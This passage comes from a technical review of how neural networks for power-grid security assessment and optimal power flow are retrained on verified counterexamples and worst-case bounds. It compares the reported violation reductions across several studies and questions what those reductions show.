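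This comparison is the closest to the missing control, but it doesn't show that verified counterexamples are inferior, because nobody had confirmed an error at any of the verification-informed points. They were random samples from the part of the input space that the proofs did not cover. The boxes covered only 40 to 50 percent of the space, so most of the remaining points were far from the threshold. Only 1.1 to 1.5 percent of them had a true ratio between 2.75 and 3.25 percent, compared with about 80 percent of the points from directed walks. Stiasny and colleagues consider verification most promising for finding adversarial examples and certifying regions. For choosing new training points, they favour the network-informed method because it needs far less computation than directed walks.

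Their results make the missing 9-bus comparison more important. If 200 points close to the boundary can more than halve the error there, 1,152 such points might have produced much of the gain that Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis report. An exact search should have a greater advantage with more inputs, because a million random points then leave most of the space unexplored.

Boundary samples had a similar benefit on larger grids, though for a different kind of model. In *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025) used pools of 10,000 samples from 39-bus and 162-bus grids to train decision trees, which classify a state through a series of yes/no questions. They scored the trees by F1, which combines false "safe" and false "unsafe" labels and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On test points very close to the boundary of the 162-bus grid,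 a tree trained mostly on boundary samples scored 0.72, compared with 0.42 for one trained on evenly spread samples. It also did just as well on evenly spread test points (0.99 against 0.98). The test points near the boundary came from the same sampling method as that tree's training data, which probably gave it some advantage.

The balance between safe and unsafe samples mattered about as much. When Giraud and colleagues drew equal numbers of both from an unbalanced set of boundary samples, the score near the boundary rose from 0.59 to 0.85. Retraining on counterexamples can upset this balance, because the search may find many more errors of one kind than the other. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis don't report how many of their 1,152 points were safe.

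### Training on simulated attacks

A developer can also retrain a classifier on inputs from ordinary attack methods, without an exact search. *Attack on Grid Event Cause Analysis* (2019) does this with a classifier that identifies the causes of grid events from voltage recordings, adding an altered copy of each of the 940 training recordings. After retraining, the classifier mislabelled only about 5 percent of the attacker's altered recordings, even at a noise level of 0.3. But the attacker had crafted these on a substitute network, so an exact search of the retrained classifier might still find errors that this attack misses.

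Training the voltage-stability classifier in *QSTAformer* on attack samples made it much more robust but lowered its accuracy by up to 5 percentage points, whereas retraining made the 9-bus classifier more accurate. The labels may explain part of the difference. Training against attacks usually gives the altered input the label of the original, which makes sense if an attacker has falsified the measurements and the grid hasn't changed. Near the security boundary, however, the altered input may be identical to a real state with the opposite label, and the network can't match both labels. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis label each added point according to the state it describes, so their new labels never conflict with the old ones.

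### Repeated rounds and larger grids

After one round of retraining, about 14 test samples for the 9-bus classifier still had an adversarial example, and Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis suggest that further rounds would make it more robust. A 2022 article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine argues more generally that developers can add misclassified points to the training data with their correct labels, retrain, and repeat until the network is as robust as they want. According to the article, networks will enter safety-critical use once operators are satisfied with the networks' certificates of performance.

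The argument is plausible, but one round of retraining isn't enough to tell how quickly the gains shrink or whether later corrections undo earlier ones. Repeated retraining can also let the test data influence the choice of network, if a developer checks the same test set after every round and stops when the result looks good. Stiasny and colleagues warn that feedback loops make it easier for test data to leak into training.

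*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) describes a more careful design for repeated rounds of retraining. It trains networks to produce conditions that should guarantee a stable power grid. A counterexample is a case that meets these conditions although the grid is unstable, which is equivalent to a false "safe". After each round, the procedure adds the counterexamples it found and new samples from around them to the training data. The nearby samples help because each counterexample alone corrects only a small part of the boundary.

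Once a round finds no counterexamples, the procedure tests the networks on a much larger validation set and on a second set of validation counterexamples from all previous rounds. The second set is used to check whether retraining has brought back an old error. If the networks fail, the procedure draws fresh samples to find new counterexamples for training, which keeps the validation cases out of the training data. *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) uses the same design. *Neural-Analytica Energy Functions for Power System Stability Analysis* (2026) also adds counterexamples and their neighbours to the training data, and gradually includes larger grids.

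The first two of these methods look for counterexamples by sampling and treat the conditions as "almost certainly" valid once sampling finds no more. Sampling can miss small regions where the conditions fail, so an exact search could replace it, at least for networks small enough to verify.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis only propose retraining for their own 162-bus classifiers. The AC classifier would be a hard test. If adversarial examples are as common around its roughly 103,000 training samples as around its test samples (31.6 percent at an ε of 1 percent), one pass would produce more than 30,000 counterexamples. But the network already mislabels 8.7 percent of its training samples, about 9,000, even though it was trained on their correct labels. The 9-bus network had the same problem on a smaller scale and still improved. With this many errors, though, the AC classifier may need more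 neurons or longer training before additional counterexamples help much. The 162-bus DC classifier, which labels 99.4 percent of its training data correctly, looks like a better candidate.

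## How far does retraining improve a network that sets generator output?

Retraining an OPF proxy on its own worst cases cut its largest possible violation of a generator limit by 31 to 76 percent, compared with a proxy that received the same number of random points. *Enriching Neural Network Training Dataset to Improve Worst-Case Performance Guarantees* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2023) reports this for four grids of 39 to 162 buses. The comparison with random points makes this result better evidence than the 9-bus classifier experiment, which had no such control. But the retrained proxies are still far from safe. On the 162-bus grid, the proxy can violate a generator limit by 43 percent of the grid's maximum load.

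### Why one worst case is too little to add

A proxy's output is a number, so the most useful counterexample is the load pattern at which it breaks a limit by the largest amount. The search for this pattern covers the whole range of loads at once and returns one point, whereas the 9-bus search started from thousands of samples and could return a counterexample for each. A single extra point has little effect on training, particularly with the loss that Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis use, which averages absolute errors. The slope of an absolute error is the same at 500 MW as at 5 MW, so a large violation has no more influence on training than a small one. If every point counts equally, one new point added to 5,000 has 0.02 percent of the total influence, while 1,000 new points in the same area have about a sixth. Another solution is to penalise the worst case directly in the loss, as Giraud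 and colleagues do.

### From one load pattern to a thousand

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis train a proxy with three hidden layers of 20 neurons to predict the active and reactive output of every generator from the active and reactive load at every bus. After 200 iterations, they pause training and solve the same kind of MILP as Venzke and colleagues to find the load pattern D* that maximizes the breach of a generator limit, v, and its maximum, v_max. The network predicts the outputs directly and the limits are fixed numbers, so the problem doesn't include the AC power-flow equations and can be solved exactly even though the proxy imitates AC-OPF.

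They then solve another MILP to find out how far the trouble extends:

maximise d = the largest |Dᵢ − D*ᵢ| over all loads i, subject to v ≥ α·v_max,

with α slightly below 1. The result is the distance to the farthest load pattern at which the violation is still almost as large as the maximum. A box that extends by d in every direction from D* then contains the severe violations.

The box also contains milder violations. Suppose the worst violation is 30 MW and α is 0.9, so the box must reach the farthest load pattern with a violation of at least 27 MW. Suppose also that the violation shrinks by 1 MW for each percentage point of change in one load, and by 10 MW for each percentage point in another. The farthest such pattern is then 3 percentage points away, along the first load, so the box extends by 3 percentage points for both loads. But a change of that size in the second load removes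 the violation completely, so some of the load patterns in the box break no limit.

To save time, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis assume that a neuron that is clearly on or off at D* stays that way throughout the box. This makes d approximate, which matters little because d is used only to choose where to sample. They draw 1,000 new load patterns from a normal distribution centred on D*, add them to the training data and train for another 200 iterations before searching again. Training lasts 600 iterations, so each network gets two rounds of new data, totalling 2,000 points.

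### Training on points without answers

Solving an AC-OPF for each new point would be slow, so Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis leave the new points without correct answers. They train a separate network alongside the proxy to predict the bus voltages. From the two predictions they calculate how far the result is from satisfying the power-flow equations, and by how much it breaks the limits on generators, voltages and lines. The full loss is

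L = Λ₀ · (average error in the predictions) + Λ_PF · (average breach of equations and limits),

where Λ₀ and Λ_PF are weights. The new points count only towards the last term.

In the town from the first section, ignoring outages, suppose the load is 240 MW and the proxy assigns 215 MW to generator A and 25 MW to generator B. A exceeds its limit by 15 MW, so retraining with the penalty lowers A's output. The penalty is zero at the cheapest valid plan (200 MW from A and 40 MW from B), but also at 180 MW from A and 60 MW from B, which costs 600 dollars more per hour. Retraining on the new points teaches the proxy to stay within the limits, but it still has to learn which plans are cheap from the samples that come with solutions.

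In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis had already trained each DC proxy on 50,000 points without answers, chosen at random rather than by a search for worst cases. They penalised every departure from the optimality conditions. Compared with an ordinary network, this reduced the worst generator violation by about 60 to 64 percent, from 365 to 133 MW on the 39-bus grid, from 572 to 209 MW on the 118-bus grid and from 1,725 to 696 MW on the 162-bus grid. In the 2023 experiment, both the retrained proxy and its control have a physics penalty, so the gain from the worst-case points is in addition to whatever the penalty achieves.

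### The test on four grids

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis generated 10,000 load patterns per grid and solved the AC-OPF for each. Every load varied independently between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value. They used half of the patterns for training, a fifth for validation and the rest for testing. They gave the control network 2,000 additional random points before training began. For both networks, they chose the loss weights that gave the lowest worst-case violation.

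| Grid | Worst violation, random points added | Worst violation, worst-case points added | Reduction | Remaining violation as a share of maximum load | Average error, random / worst-case points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 6.08 MVA | 4.18 MVA | 31% | 0.06% | 0.56% / 0.52% |
| 57-bus | 1,280 MVA | 304 MVA | 76% | 22% | 1.2% / 1.1% |
| 118-bus | 1,879 MVA | 600 MVA | 68% | 13% | 0.36% / 0.35% |
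| 162-bus | 7,552 MVA | 5,212 MVA | 31% | 43% | 1.4% / 1.2% |

The average error fell slightly on every grid, so improving the worst case did not make ordinary predictions less accurate. The 57-bus control has an average error of only 1.2 percent, but for one permitted load pattern its output violates a generator limit by 1,280 MVA, on a grid with a maximum load of 1,375 MVA.

The 39-bus violations look too small. The ordinary DC proxy for the same grid had a worst violation of 365 MW, and the other three AC controls have violations of hundreds or thousands of MVA. The 39-bus figures may be in per unit, in which case 6.08 would mean 608 MVA on the usual 100 MVA base. The 31 percent reduction would be the same, but the remaining violation would be about 6 percent of maximum load.

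Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also tracked the worst violation during training. From iteration 200 onwards, it fell steeply in all four retrained proxies. In the controls, it fell only slightly on two grids and rose on the 57-bus and 162-bus grids, so more training on random data can increase the worst violation.

The paper also reports that the box around the worst case shrank, for example from 5 to 1 percent of nominal load on the 57-bus grid, and concludes that the proxy became safer in more of the input space. The smaller box is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because each box is measured against that network's own maximum violation. If the violation falls away from its peak as steeply as before, a peak that is 76 percent lower produces a box that is 76 percent narrower. On three of the four grids the box shrank by about as much as the peak did, and on the 118-bus grid it shrank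 by less.

### What the random points rule out

The 9-bus experiment left open whether the classifier improved because of more data or longer training. Neither can explain the results here, because both proxies had 7,000 training points, the same kind of loss and 600 iterations. The proxies differed in where their extra points lay and when they received them. The timing should have favoured the control, which had its extra points from the start, while the retrained proxy received half of its new points after iteration 200 and the other half after iteration 400.

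The 2,000 random points almost certainly included none inside the box around a worst case. With a d of 3 percent of nominal load, the box covers at most 15 percent of each load's permitted range. The 39-bus grid has 21 loads, so even if only active power mattered, a random point would fall inside the box less than once in 10¹⁷ attempts. Venzke and colleagues recommend a wider training range to cover the worst cases at its edges, but sampling around a worst case puts data there directly.

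Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis give one figure per network and no spread over repeated training runs. In the wind-hub experiment by Stiasny and colleagues, restarting training from different random weights changed the average error of the basic networks by 25 to 42 percent (one standard deviation). The reductions of 31 percent on two grids could therefore be partly luck, but the reductions of 68 and 76 percent are harder to explain that way. If the worst-case points made no difference, all four comparisons would still show a reduction by chance one time in 16.

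The control also doesn't show that the search has to be exact. A developer could run the network on a million random load patterns, which takes seconds, and then sample more patterns near the worst one. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis did not test this. It would probably work on a small grid but less well on a large one. Even 100,000 samples fell far short of the true worst case of the 118-bus DC proxies, so a developer who relied on samples would start from a much milder failure, perhaps in a different part of the input space. A local search from there might get closer to the true worst case.

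### Generator limits and the limits nobody checked

The worst-case search covered only generator limits. Overloaded lines and low voltages are harder to rule out, and Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis don't report whether the retrained proxies cause fewer of them. The physics penalty includes line and voltage limits, but it is calculated from the voltages that the separate network predicts, which will differ from the grid's real voltages after the proxy has set the generators.

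Their earlier DC results suggest that penalising breaches of one limit doesn't reliably reduce breaches of others. When they penalised only breaches of generator limits, the worst line overload roughly halved on the 39-bus and 118-bus grids. On the 162-bus grid, the worst generator violation halved (from 1,725 to 861 MW), but the worst line overload fell only from 1,224 to 1,193 MW. Some versions also increased the proxy's worst excess cost. With an exponential penalty on the 118-bus grid, it rose from 13 to 17 percent, while the worst generator violation fell by more than two thirds.

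Generator limits are also the easiest to enforce without any retraining. A designer can clip each prediction to its permitted range:

x̂ = x_max − max(0, x_max − max(x_min, h)),

where h is the raw prediction and x_min and x_max are the limits. This takes two more ReLU steps. In the town, clipping would reduce A's 215 MW to 200 MW, but the plan would then supply only 225 of the 240 MW of load. B has to make up the missing 15 MW, and on a real grid that changes the flows on the lines. The benefit of retraining over clipping would be better dispatch plans overall, and a fall in generator violations is only indirect evidence of that.

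### Cheaper ways to choose the points

The wind-hub networks of Stiasny and colleagues also output a number. Directed walks usually reduced the error near the 3 percent threshold the most, but the methods rank differently by error over the whole input space. The table shows the mean whole-space error over 100 training runs.

| How the first samples were chosen | 625 samples | With directed walks | With network-informed points | With verification-informed points | With a slope penalty, no new points | 1,296 ordinary samples |
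|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Latin hypercube | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Uniform random | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Network-informed points reduced the overall error by about 28 percent each time, directed walks by 13 to 22 percent and verification-informed points by 12 to 27 percent. Part of this reduction comes from having more data. If the error falls as a power of the number of samples, the improvement from 625 to 1,296 ordinary samples implies that adding 200 ordinary samples would have cut the error by about a fifth. Directed walks did no better than that overall, although they did much better near the threshold. Similarly, the AC proxies improved a lot in the region that the new points cover but only a little on average.

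The slope penalty needs no new points. At each existing sample, it compares the slope of the network's output with the slope of the true damping ratio, which the directed walks calculate anyway. Each sample then also provides information about how the damping ratio changes nearby. On the two randomly drawn datasets, the penalty reduced the overall error more than doubling the number of samples did. The effect was smaller on evenly spaced samples, probably because they already show how the output changes from one point to the next.

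In *Robust Training for AC-OPF (Student Abstract)* (2023), Beylunioğlu, Pirnia and colleagues choose new training points by prediction error alone. In each round, they randomly pick 150 known samples that the proxy predicts badly and create two new points from each by changing the loads by up to 20 percent. On a 6-bus grid, the mean squared error was 1.20, compared with 2.16 for ordinary training on the same number of samples and 1.70 for ordinary training on the full dataset. These are averages over 300 training runs, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the differences.

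The experiment measures only the average error, so it doesn't show what happens in the worst cases. It also didn't save any calculations. Beylunioğlu and colleagues had no time to solve an AC-OPF for every new point, so for each one they used the solution for the most similar load pattern among 16,000 they had solved in advance. Some of those solutions must be slightly wrong for the new loads.

Their tests on simple mathematical functions show that adding points where a network does badly can make it less accurate overall. For a function of two variables, ordinary training on the large dataset gave an error of 0.090. Their procedure reduced this to 0.045 when it began with random samples but raised it to 0.209 when it began with evenly spaced ones. Moving the new points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, as an attacker would, gave errors of 0.156 and 0.180. The procedure keeps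 the working training set at a constant size, so difficult points may have displaced ordinary ones that the network also needed. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis avoid this by keeping all the original samples.

A more recent method looks at which grid limits are binding. In the town with N-1 security, A covers the whole load up to 100 MW. Above that, A stays at 100 MW and B supplies the rest. The correct output for A therefore has a kink at 100 MW, where a limit starts to bind. A network trained without samples on both sides of the kink will tend to round it off. A large grid has many such kinks, because different combinations of limits bind under different load patterns.

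Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, select new training samples for AC proxies by dividing the load patterns into groups, measuring the proxy's error in each group on validation data, and labelling more samples from the groups where the error is larger. An earlier method did the same and had good average results but some very large errors. Li and colleagues add the condition that new samples should have the same binding limits as the validation points that the proxy got wrong. Finding the binding limits exactly would require solving the OPF first, so they train another network to predict them.

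With the same number of solved samples, they report better results than existing sampling methods and significantly smaller errors in the tail. They give the 90th percentile, the error that one prediction in ten exceeds, as an example of a tail measure. Errors above that level are far more common than the error at the single worst pattern that a MILP finds, and a proxy could improve on this measure without any change in its worst case. For errors that occur regularly, though, the method may be the better use of computing time, since it needs no verification.

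### Retraining with a safety margin

Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Ensuring DNN Solution Feasibility for Optimization Problems with Convex Constraints*, use both worst-case points and tighter limits to train a proxy for DC-OPF. The training solutions stay a fixed percentage inside the real limits, so the proxy can be wrong by up to that margin without breaking any of them.

The margin has to be smaller when the grid is more heavily loaded. With N-1 security, the town can get at most 100 MW from A and 150 MW from B, or 250 MW in total. If the load never exceeds 230 MW, both limits can shrink by 8 percent and every load still has a valid solution. At the maximum load, the proxy learns to assign 92 MW to A and 138 MW to B, and an error of 8 MW in either direction stays within the real limits. If the load can reach 245 MW, the margin is only 2 percent and the proxy has to be much more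 accurate.

Zhao and colleagues first train the proxy on randomly drawn loads, then use a MILP to find the load pattern with the largest violation of the tightened limits. If that violation is within the margin, the proxy provably meets the real limits for every permitted load, and they stop. Otherwise they draw samples around the worst pattern, solve the tightened OPF for each, and retrain on the enlarged dataset until the proxy meets the real limits at all the new samples or training reaches a maximum number of passes. Then they search again. Unlike Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, they give the network the correct answer for each new point, which is practical because a DC-OPF is much quicker to solve than an AC-OPF.

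With a margin of 7 percent, the procedure finished in at most 52 rounds. Zhao and colleagues report that on grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses, every solution stayed within the limits, including the line limits that the 2023 search left out. They also report that the solutions cost less than 0.19 percent more than the optimum and were found up to 228 times faster than with a conventional solver.

The results go well beyond a reduction of 31 to 76 percent, but retraining accounts for only part of the improvement. The margin absorbs errors that would otherwise count as violations, clipping keeps each predicted output within its own range, and Zhao and colleagues first check that the network is large enough for the task. The number of retraining rounds probably matters too. The 2023 proxies went through only two, and more would probably have reduced the violation further on the 162-bus grid.

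Zhao and colleagues also prove that their procedure succeeds after enough rounds, provided that each retraining keeps the proxy within the limits around all the earlier worst cases. Training doesn't guarantee this, because each correction can undo earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues leave the AC equations for future work and expect the optimisation problems for those equations to be harder. For general nonlinear limits, the solver may miss the worst load pattern, in which case its result doesn't prove that the proxy is safe.

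## Does training against a proven worst-case bound do more than adding counterexamples?

Retraining on counterexamples corrects a network at the points added to its training data. A developer can instead calculate a proven upper bound on violations over the whole permitted range of loads and add it to the training loss. On the largest grid tested so far, this lowered the bound on voltage violations from 53 to 0.35 pu. Much of that drop probably came from the network becoming easier to analyse rather than safer. The published power-grid experiments don't compare this approach with adding counterexamples.

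### Putting the worst case into the loss

The loss has two terms:

L = Λ₀ · (average error on the training data) + Λ_wc · (worst violation over all permitted loads),

where the weights Λ₀ and Λ_wc set how much each term matters. The second term doesn't depend on the training data, so a violation counts in full even if no sample comes near it.

Suppose a crude proxy for the town sets generator A's output to

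p̂ = w · (load − 40) + 40, with w = 0.875,

for loads between 40 and 240 MW. Ignoring outages, A should supply everything up to its limit of 200 MW. The worst violation occurs at 240 MW, where the proxy assigns 215 MW to A. Lowering w by 0.01 reduces this violation by 2 MW. But it also takes 1.1 MW off A's output at a load of 150 MW, where the proxy already assigns A 14 MW too little. The two terms pull w in opposite directions, and their weights decide the compromise. A larger network has more freedom to lower the peak without disturbing its other answers.

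Training requires calculating how the second term changes with each of the network's weights. This is easy in the town example, but in a real network the worst violation has to be found by a search.

### An exact search in every training step

In *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) start with a period of ordinary training, then solve a MILP at every step to find the load pattern with the worst violation. The solution also shows which neurons are on and which are off at that load pattern. They assume that a very small change in the weights does not change which neurons are on. With the on/off pattern fixed, the search becomes a linear program, and existing software can calculate how its optimum changes with the weights.

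Each step searches the whole input region but, in effect, trains on one counterexample. The slope of a maximum is the slope at the point where it occurs, so in the town only the load of 240 MW influences the second term. The method is therefore closer to the dataset enrichment in the previous section than it first appears. The main differences are that it searches again after every step instead of every 200, and that the worst case has its own weight in the loss instead of counting as one sample among thousands. It also stops training on a worst case as soon as another load pattern becomes worse, although a later search would find the old one if it became the worst again.

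To save time, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis used the worst-case term to adjust only the last layer of weights, which in most of their tests had 8 to 10 times as much influence on the worst violation as any other layer. Their networks are small, with three hidden layers of 15 neurons. They compared each one with an ordinary network and one whose loss penalises generator violations on the training samples. The table gives the exact worst violation of a generator limit in megawatts, for loads between 60 and 100 percent of nominal.

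| Grid | Ordinary network | Penalty on training samples | Penalty on the worst case | Reduction from ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus, DC | 741 | 459 | 419 | 43% |
| 57-bus, DC | 1,708 | 1,230 | 361 | 79% |
| 118-bus, DC | 2,374 | 2,334 | 1,801 | 24% |
| 162-bus, DC | 12,202 | 11,418 | 6,985 | 43% |
| 39-bus, AC | 42 | 42 | 0 | 100% |
| 57-bus, AC | 13 | 13 | 6 | 54% |
| 118-bus, AC | 8,679 | 9,069 | 4,659 | 46% |
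| 162-bus, AC | 13,342 | 13,141 | 10,305 | 23% |

In their text, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis claim reductions of 30 to 80 percent under the DC equations and more than 25 percent under the AC equations, which slightly overstates the reductions for two of the grids. The average error on test data stayed about the same or fell.

The middle columns are the best evidence for searching the whole region. On the 39-bus DC grid, a penalty on the training samples achieved nearly as much as the search. On the two larger grids, the penalty achieved almost nothing, and under the AC equations it made the 118-bus network slightly worse. This is probably because large violations rarely occur at the training samples, so the penalty has little to correct.

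For the 39-bus AC network, the search proves that no permitted load pattern pushes any generator over its limit. At the other extreme, the 162-bus AC network can still breach a generator limit by 142 percent of the grid's maximum load. Each result comes from one network, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The searches make training slow. It took one to two hours, compared with three to five minutes for an ordinary network, and the time grows with the size of the network. To save time, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis also tried training the network normally and reducing its worst violation afterwards. They preserved ordinary accuracy by penalizing changes to the weights that matter most for it (elastic weight consolidation). This took only 10 to 15 extra minutes and cut the worst violation of the two larger AC networks by 20 to 30 percent. But it had to stop after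 about 25 steps, because beyond that the 118-bus network gained little more safety and lost accuracy, and the worst violation of the 162-bus network began to rise again.

### Bounds in place of exact searches

Exact searches become impractical for larger networks, especially when the AC equations are included. Giraud and colleagues therefore use bound propagation during training. In every epoch (one pass through the training data), alpha-CROWN computes bounds on the network's outputs that hold for any load between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. The penalty is the amount by which these bounds fall outside the grid's limits. Because the bounds are functions of the network's weights, training can adjust the weights to tighten them, as with any other loss.

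This penalty acts on the whole region because it uses an upper bound that holds for every load pattern at once, rather than a specific worst pattern. The drawback is that the bound may be far above anything the network can produce.

The AC equations add two complications, because alpha-CROWN works with straight lines. One is the size of a voltage or current, which is the square root of a² + b² for a real part a and an imaginary part b. Giraud and colleagues replace it with a guaranteed overestimate,

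max(|a|, |b|) + 0.414 · min(|a|, |b|),

and a similar underestimate, each wrong by at most about 8 percent. A voltage with parts 0.8 and 0.6 has a true size of 1.0 pu and an overestimate of 1.05 pu. At the worst angle, the overestimate is 1.08 pu. If the upper limit is 1.06 pu, the penalty would then punish a perfectly normal voltage.

The other complication is power, which involves products of voltages and currents. If a voltage v lies between v_L and v_U and a current i between i_L and i_U, then

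v·i ≤ v_U·i + i_L·v − v_U·i_L
v·i ≤ v_L·i + i_U·v − v_L·i_U,

and two similar inequalities bound the product from below. Together they form a McCormick envelope, the tightest set of straight limits around a product. In the middle of the ranges, each limit is wrong by a quarter of the product of their widths. With a voltage between 0.9 and 1.1 and a current between 0 and 2, a true product of 1.0 has limits of 0.9 and 1.1. If the voltage could be anywhere in a range 50 pu wide and the current in one 100 pu wide, the error would be 1,250 pu. Loose bounds on voltage therefore produce absurd bounds on power, and tightening the former during training also tightens the latter.

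This probably explains the order in which Giraud and colleagues introduce the penalties. The worst-case penalties on voltages and currents start at epoch 50, and those on generator limits start at epoch 300, when the envelopes should be narrower. Pruning begins at epoch 500, and training ends after 1,000 epochs. They then verify the finished network, using the binary search with alpha-beta-CROWN to find a certified bound for each kind of limit.

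### Predicting generator settings or predicting voltages

Giraud and colleagues train both types of AC proxy for each grid, with and without the worst-case penalty. For the power network, which predicts generator settings, the penalty can cover only active power and voltage at the generators. A conventional power flow calculates the rest, including line flows, so the penalty can't target line overloads. On the 300-bus grid, the worst overload in the test set was 177 percent above the line's rating with the penalty, compared with 120 percent without it. On the 793-bus grid, the worst overload was slightly lower with the penalty, at 47 percent compared with 51 percent.

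For the voltage network, which predicts the voltage at every bus, the penalty can cover every kind of limit. This network is also faster because it skips the power flow. Giraud and colleagues report speedups over conventional optimisation of 6,780 to 60,397 times, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power networks.

However, the voltage network is harder to train because it has more outputs and small voltage errors can become large current errors. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 pu, on which a voltage error of 0.01 pu causes a current error of about 50 pu.

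The table shows the certified bounds without and then with the worst-case penalty. Power and voltage are in per unit. The line figures are the excess over a line's rating, divided by that rating.

| Grid | Power network: generator power | Power network: generator voltage | Voltage network: generator power | Voltage network: bus voltage | Voltage network: line flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 2.37 → 1.31 | 1.09 → 0.02 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 10.96 → 0.00 |
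| 118-bus | 6.06 → 1.14 | 0.50 → 0.00 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 8.25 → 0.61 |
| 300-bus | 29.73 → 16.50 | 2.33 → 0.10 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 5.28 → 0.71 |
| 793-bus | 38.86 → 4.11 | 2.83 → 0.09 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 38.33 → 2.12 |

All the bounds fell, usually by much more than half. The smallest reductions, about 45 percent, were in generator power for the 57-bus and 300-bus power networks, although Giraud and colleagues report a minimum reduction of 55 percent for the power networks.

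The penalty added a modest amount of training time compared with the 2022 method. Training took 1.12 times as long for the 57-bus voltage network (1.55 hours) and 1.42 times as long for the 793-bus one (28.3 hours instead of 19.9). Training time for the power networks was almost unchanged. Training for the two larger grids had to run on CPUs, partly because the GPUs didn't have enough memory.

### Safer, or only easier to prove?

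A certified bound can fall without any change in what the network does. The two-neuron network used earlier to explain bound propagation computes

d = max(0, x − 0.4) − max(0, x − 0.5)

for x between 0.4 and 0.8. The true maximum of d is 0.1, but interval arithmetic gives a ceiling of 0.4. A network with one neuron can produce exactly the same outputs over this range:

d = 0.1 − max(0, 0.5 − x).

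For the second network, interval arithmetic gives the correct bound of 0.1. Replacing the first network with the second would therefore cut the certified bound by 75 percent without changing any outputs. Alpha-CROWN is less prone to overestimating the worst case than interval arithmetic, but it still does so in large networks, and training that penalises the bound will favour weights that make the output easy to bound.

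Without the penalty, the bounds on the 793-bus grid are too large to plausibly describe the network's real behaviour. A bound of 3,820 pu is 382,000 MW on the usual 100 MVA base, or 29 times the grid's nominal load. Giraud and colleagues attribute such values to loose relaxations and short time limits. They say verifying generator power is impractical for voltage networks trained without the penalty.

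If the networks had become much safer, the largest violations in the test data might also have fallen. For the voltage networks, these hardly changed:

| Grid | Generator power (pu) | Generator reactive power (pu) | Bus voltage (pu) | Line flow (multiple of rating) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 → 1.48 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
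| 300-bus | 3.80 → 3.70 | 0.83 → 0.67 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 0.13 → 0.36 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.39 → 0.54 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.08 |

Nine of the 16 figures rose and five fell. The true worst case lies between the test result and the certified bound. For voltage on the 793-bus grid, that is between 0.01 and 53 pu without the penalty, and between 0.05 and 0.35 pu with it. The second range lies inside the first, so the figures don't prove that the network trained with the penalty is safer, and the same is true of every other quantity in the table. For voltage, they prove only that this network's worst case can't exceed 0.35 pu, whereas the 53 pu bound for the other network is too loose to be useful.

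Some real improvement is still likely. The test loads are correlated, so testing on them reveals little about the corners of the permitted range, where untreated networks tend to fail. For DC proxies on a 300-bus grid, Venzke and colleagues found that the exact worst generator violation was 7.7 times the largest sampled one. The same ratio would put the untreated 793-bus network's worst generator violation at about 6 pu, above the 4.66 pu that the treated network provably can't exceed. This estimate is very rough, but it suggests a real gain much closer to a factor of one or two than to the factor of 820 between the two bounds.

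The bounds for networks trained without the penalty differ greatly between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Giraud and colleagues trained a 793-bus voltage network with 100 neurons per layer, and the penalty lowered its certified voltage bound only from 1.57 to 1.38 pu. In the revised version, which uses larger layers, the same bound falls from 53.0 to 0.35 pu. The final bound is much lower than before, but most of the apparent increase in the penalty's effect comes from the higher starting bound.

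The 2022 results don't have this problem, because a completed MILP gives the exact maximum. A 46 percent reduction there means that the worst violation itself shrank by 46 percent. Exact searches on the smaller power networks of Giraud and colleagues, whose generator settings are direct outputs, could show how much of the fall in their bounds comes from smaller worst violations.

### What the remaining bounds allow

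Giraud and colleagues accept that a bound of 0.35 pu on voltage violations may have to fall further before operators can use such networks widely. If the lower voltage limit is 0.94 pu, a violation of 0.35 pu means a voltage of 0.59 pu, at which no grid could operate normally. So the certificate doesn't rule out a prediction that amounts to a voltage collapse, even though the worst test sample was only 0.05 pu outside the limits.

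They are less concerned about the 4.66 pu (466 MW) figure for generator power, because an operator can clamp each generator's setting to its permitted range. An operator can't do the same for voltages and line flows, so a certificate for them is more useful. The clearest success is on the 57-bus grid, where the verifier proved that the voltage network's predictions never overload a line.

These proofs apply to the grid state that the network predicts, and the loads implied by that state differ from the real ones. On the 793-bus grid, the worst-case penalty lowered the average match between implied and real loads at individual buses from 89.5 to 84.9 percent for active power and from 81.7 to 72.0 percent for reactive power. The match improved slightly on the 300-bus grid and changed little on the two smaller ones. When the loads are as far off as on the 793-bus grid, a proof that the predicted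 flows respect the limits is weaker evidence that the real flows do.

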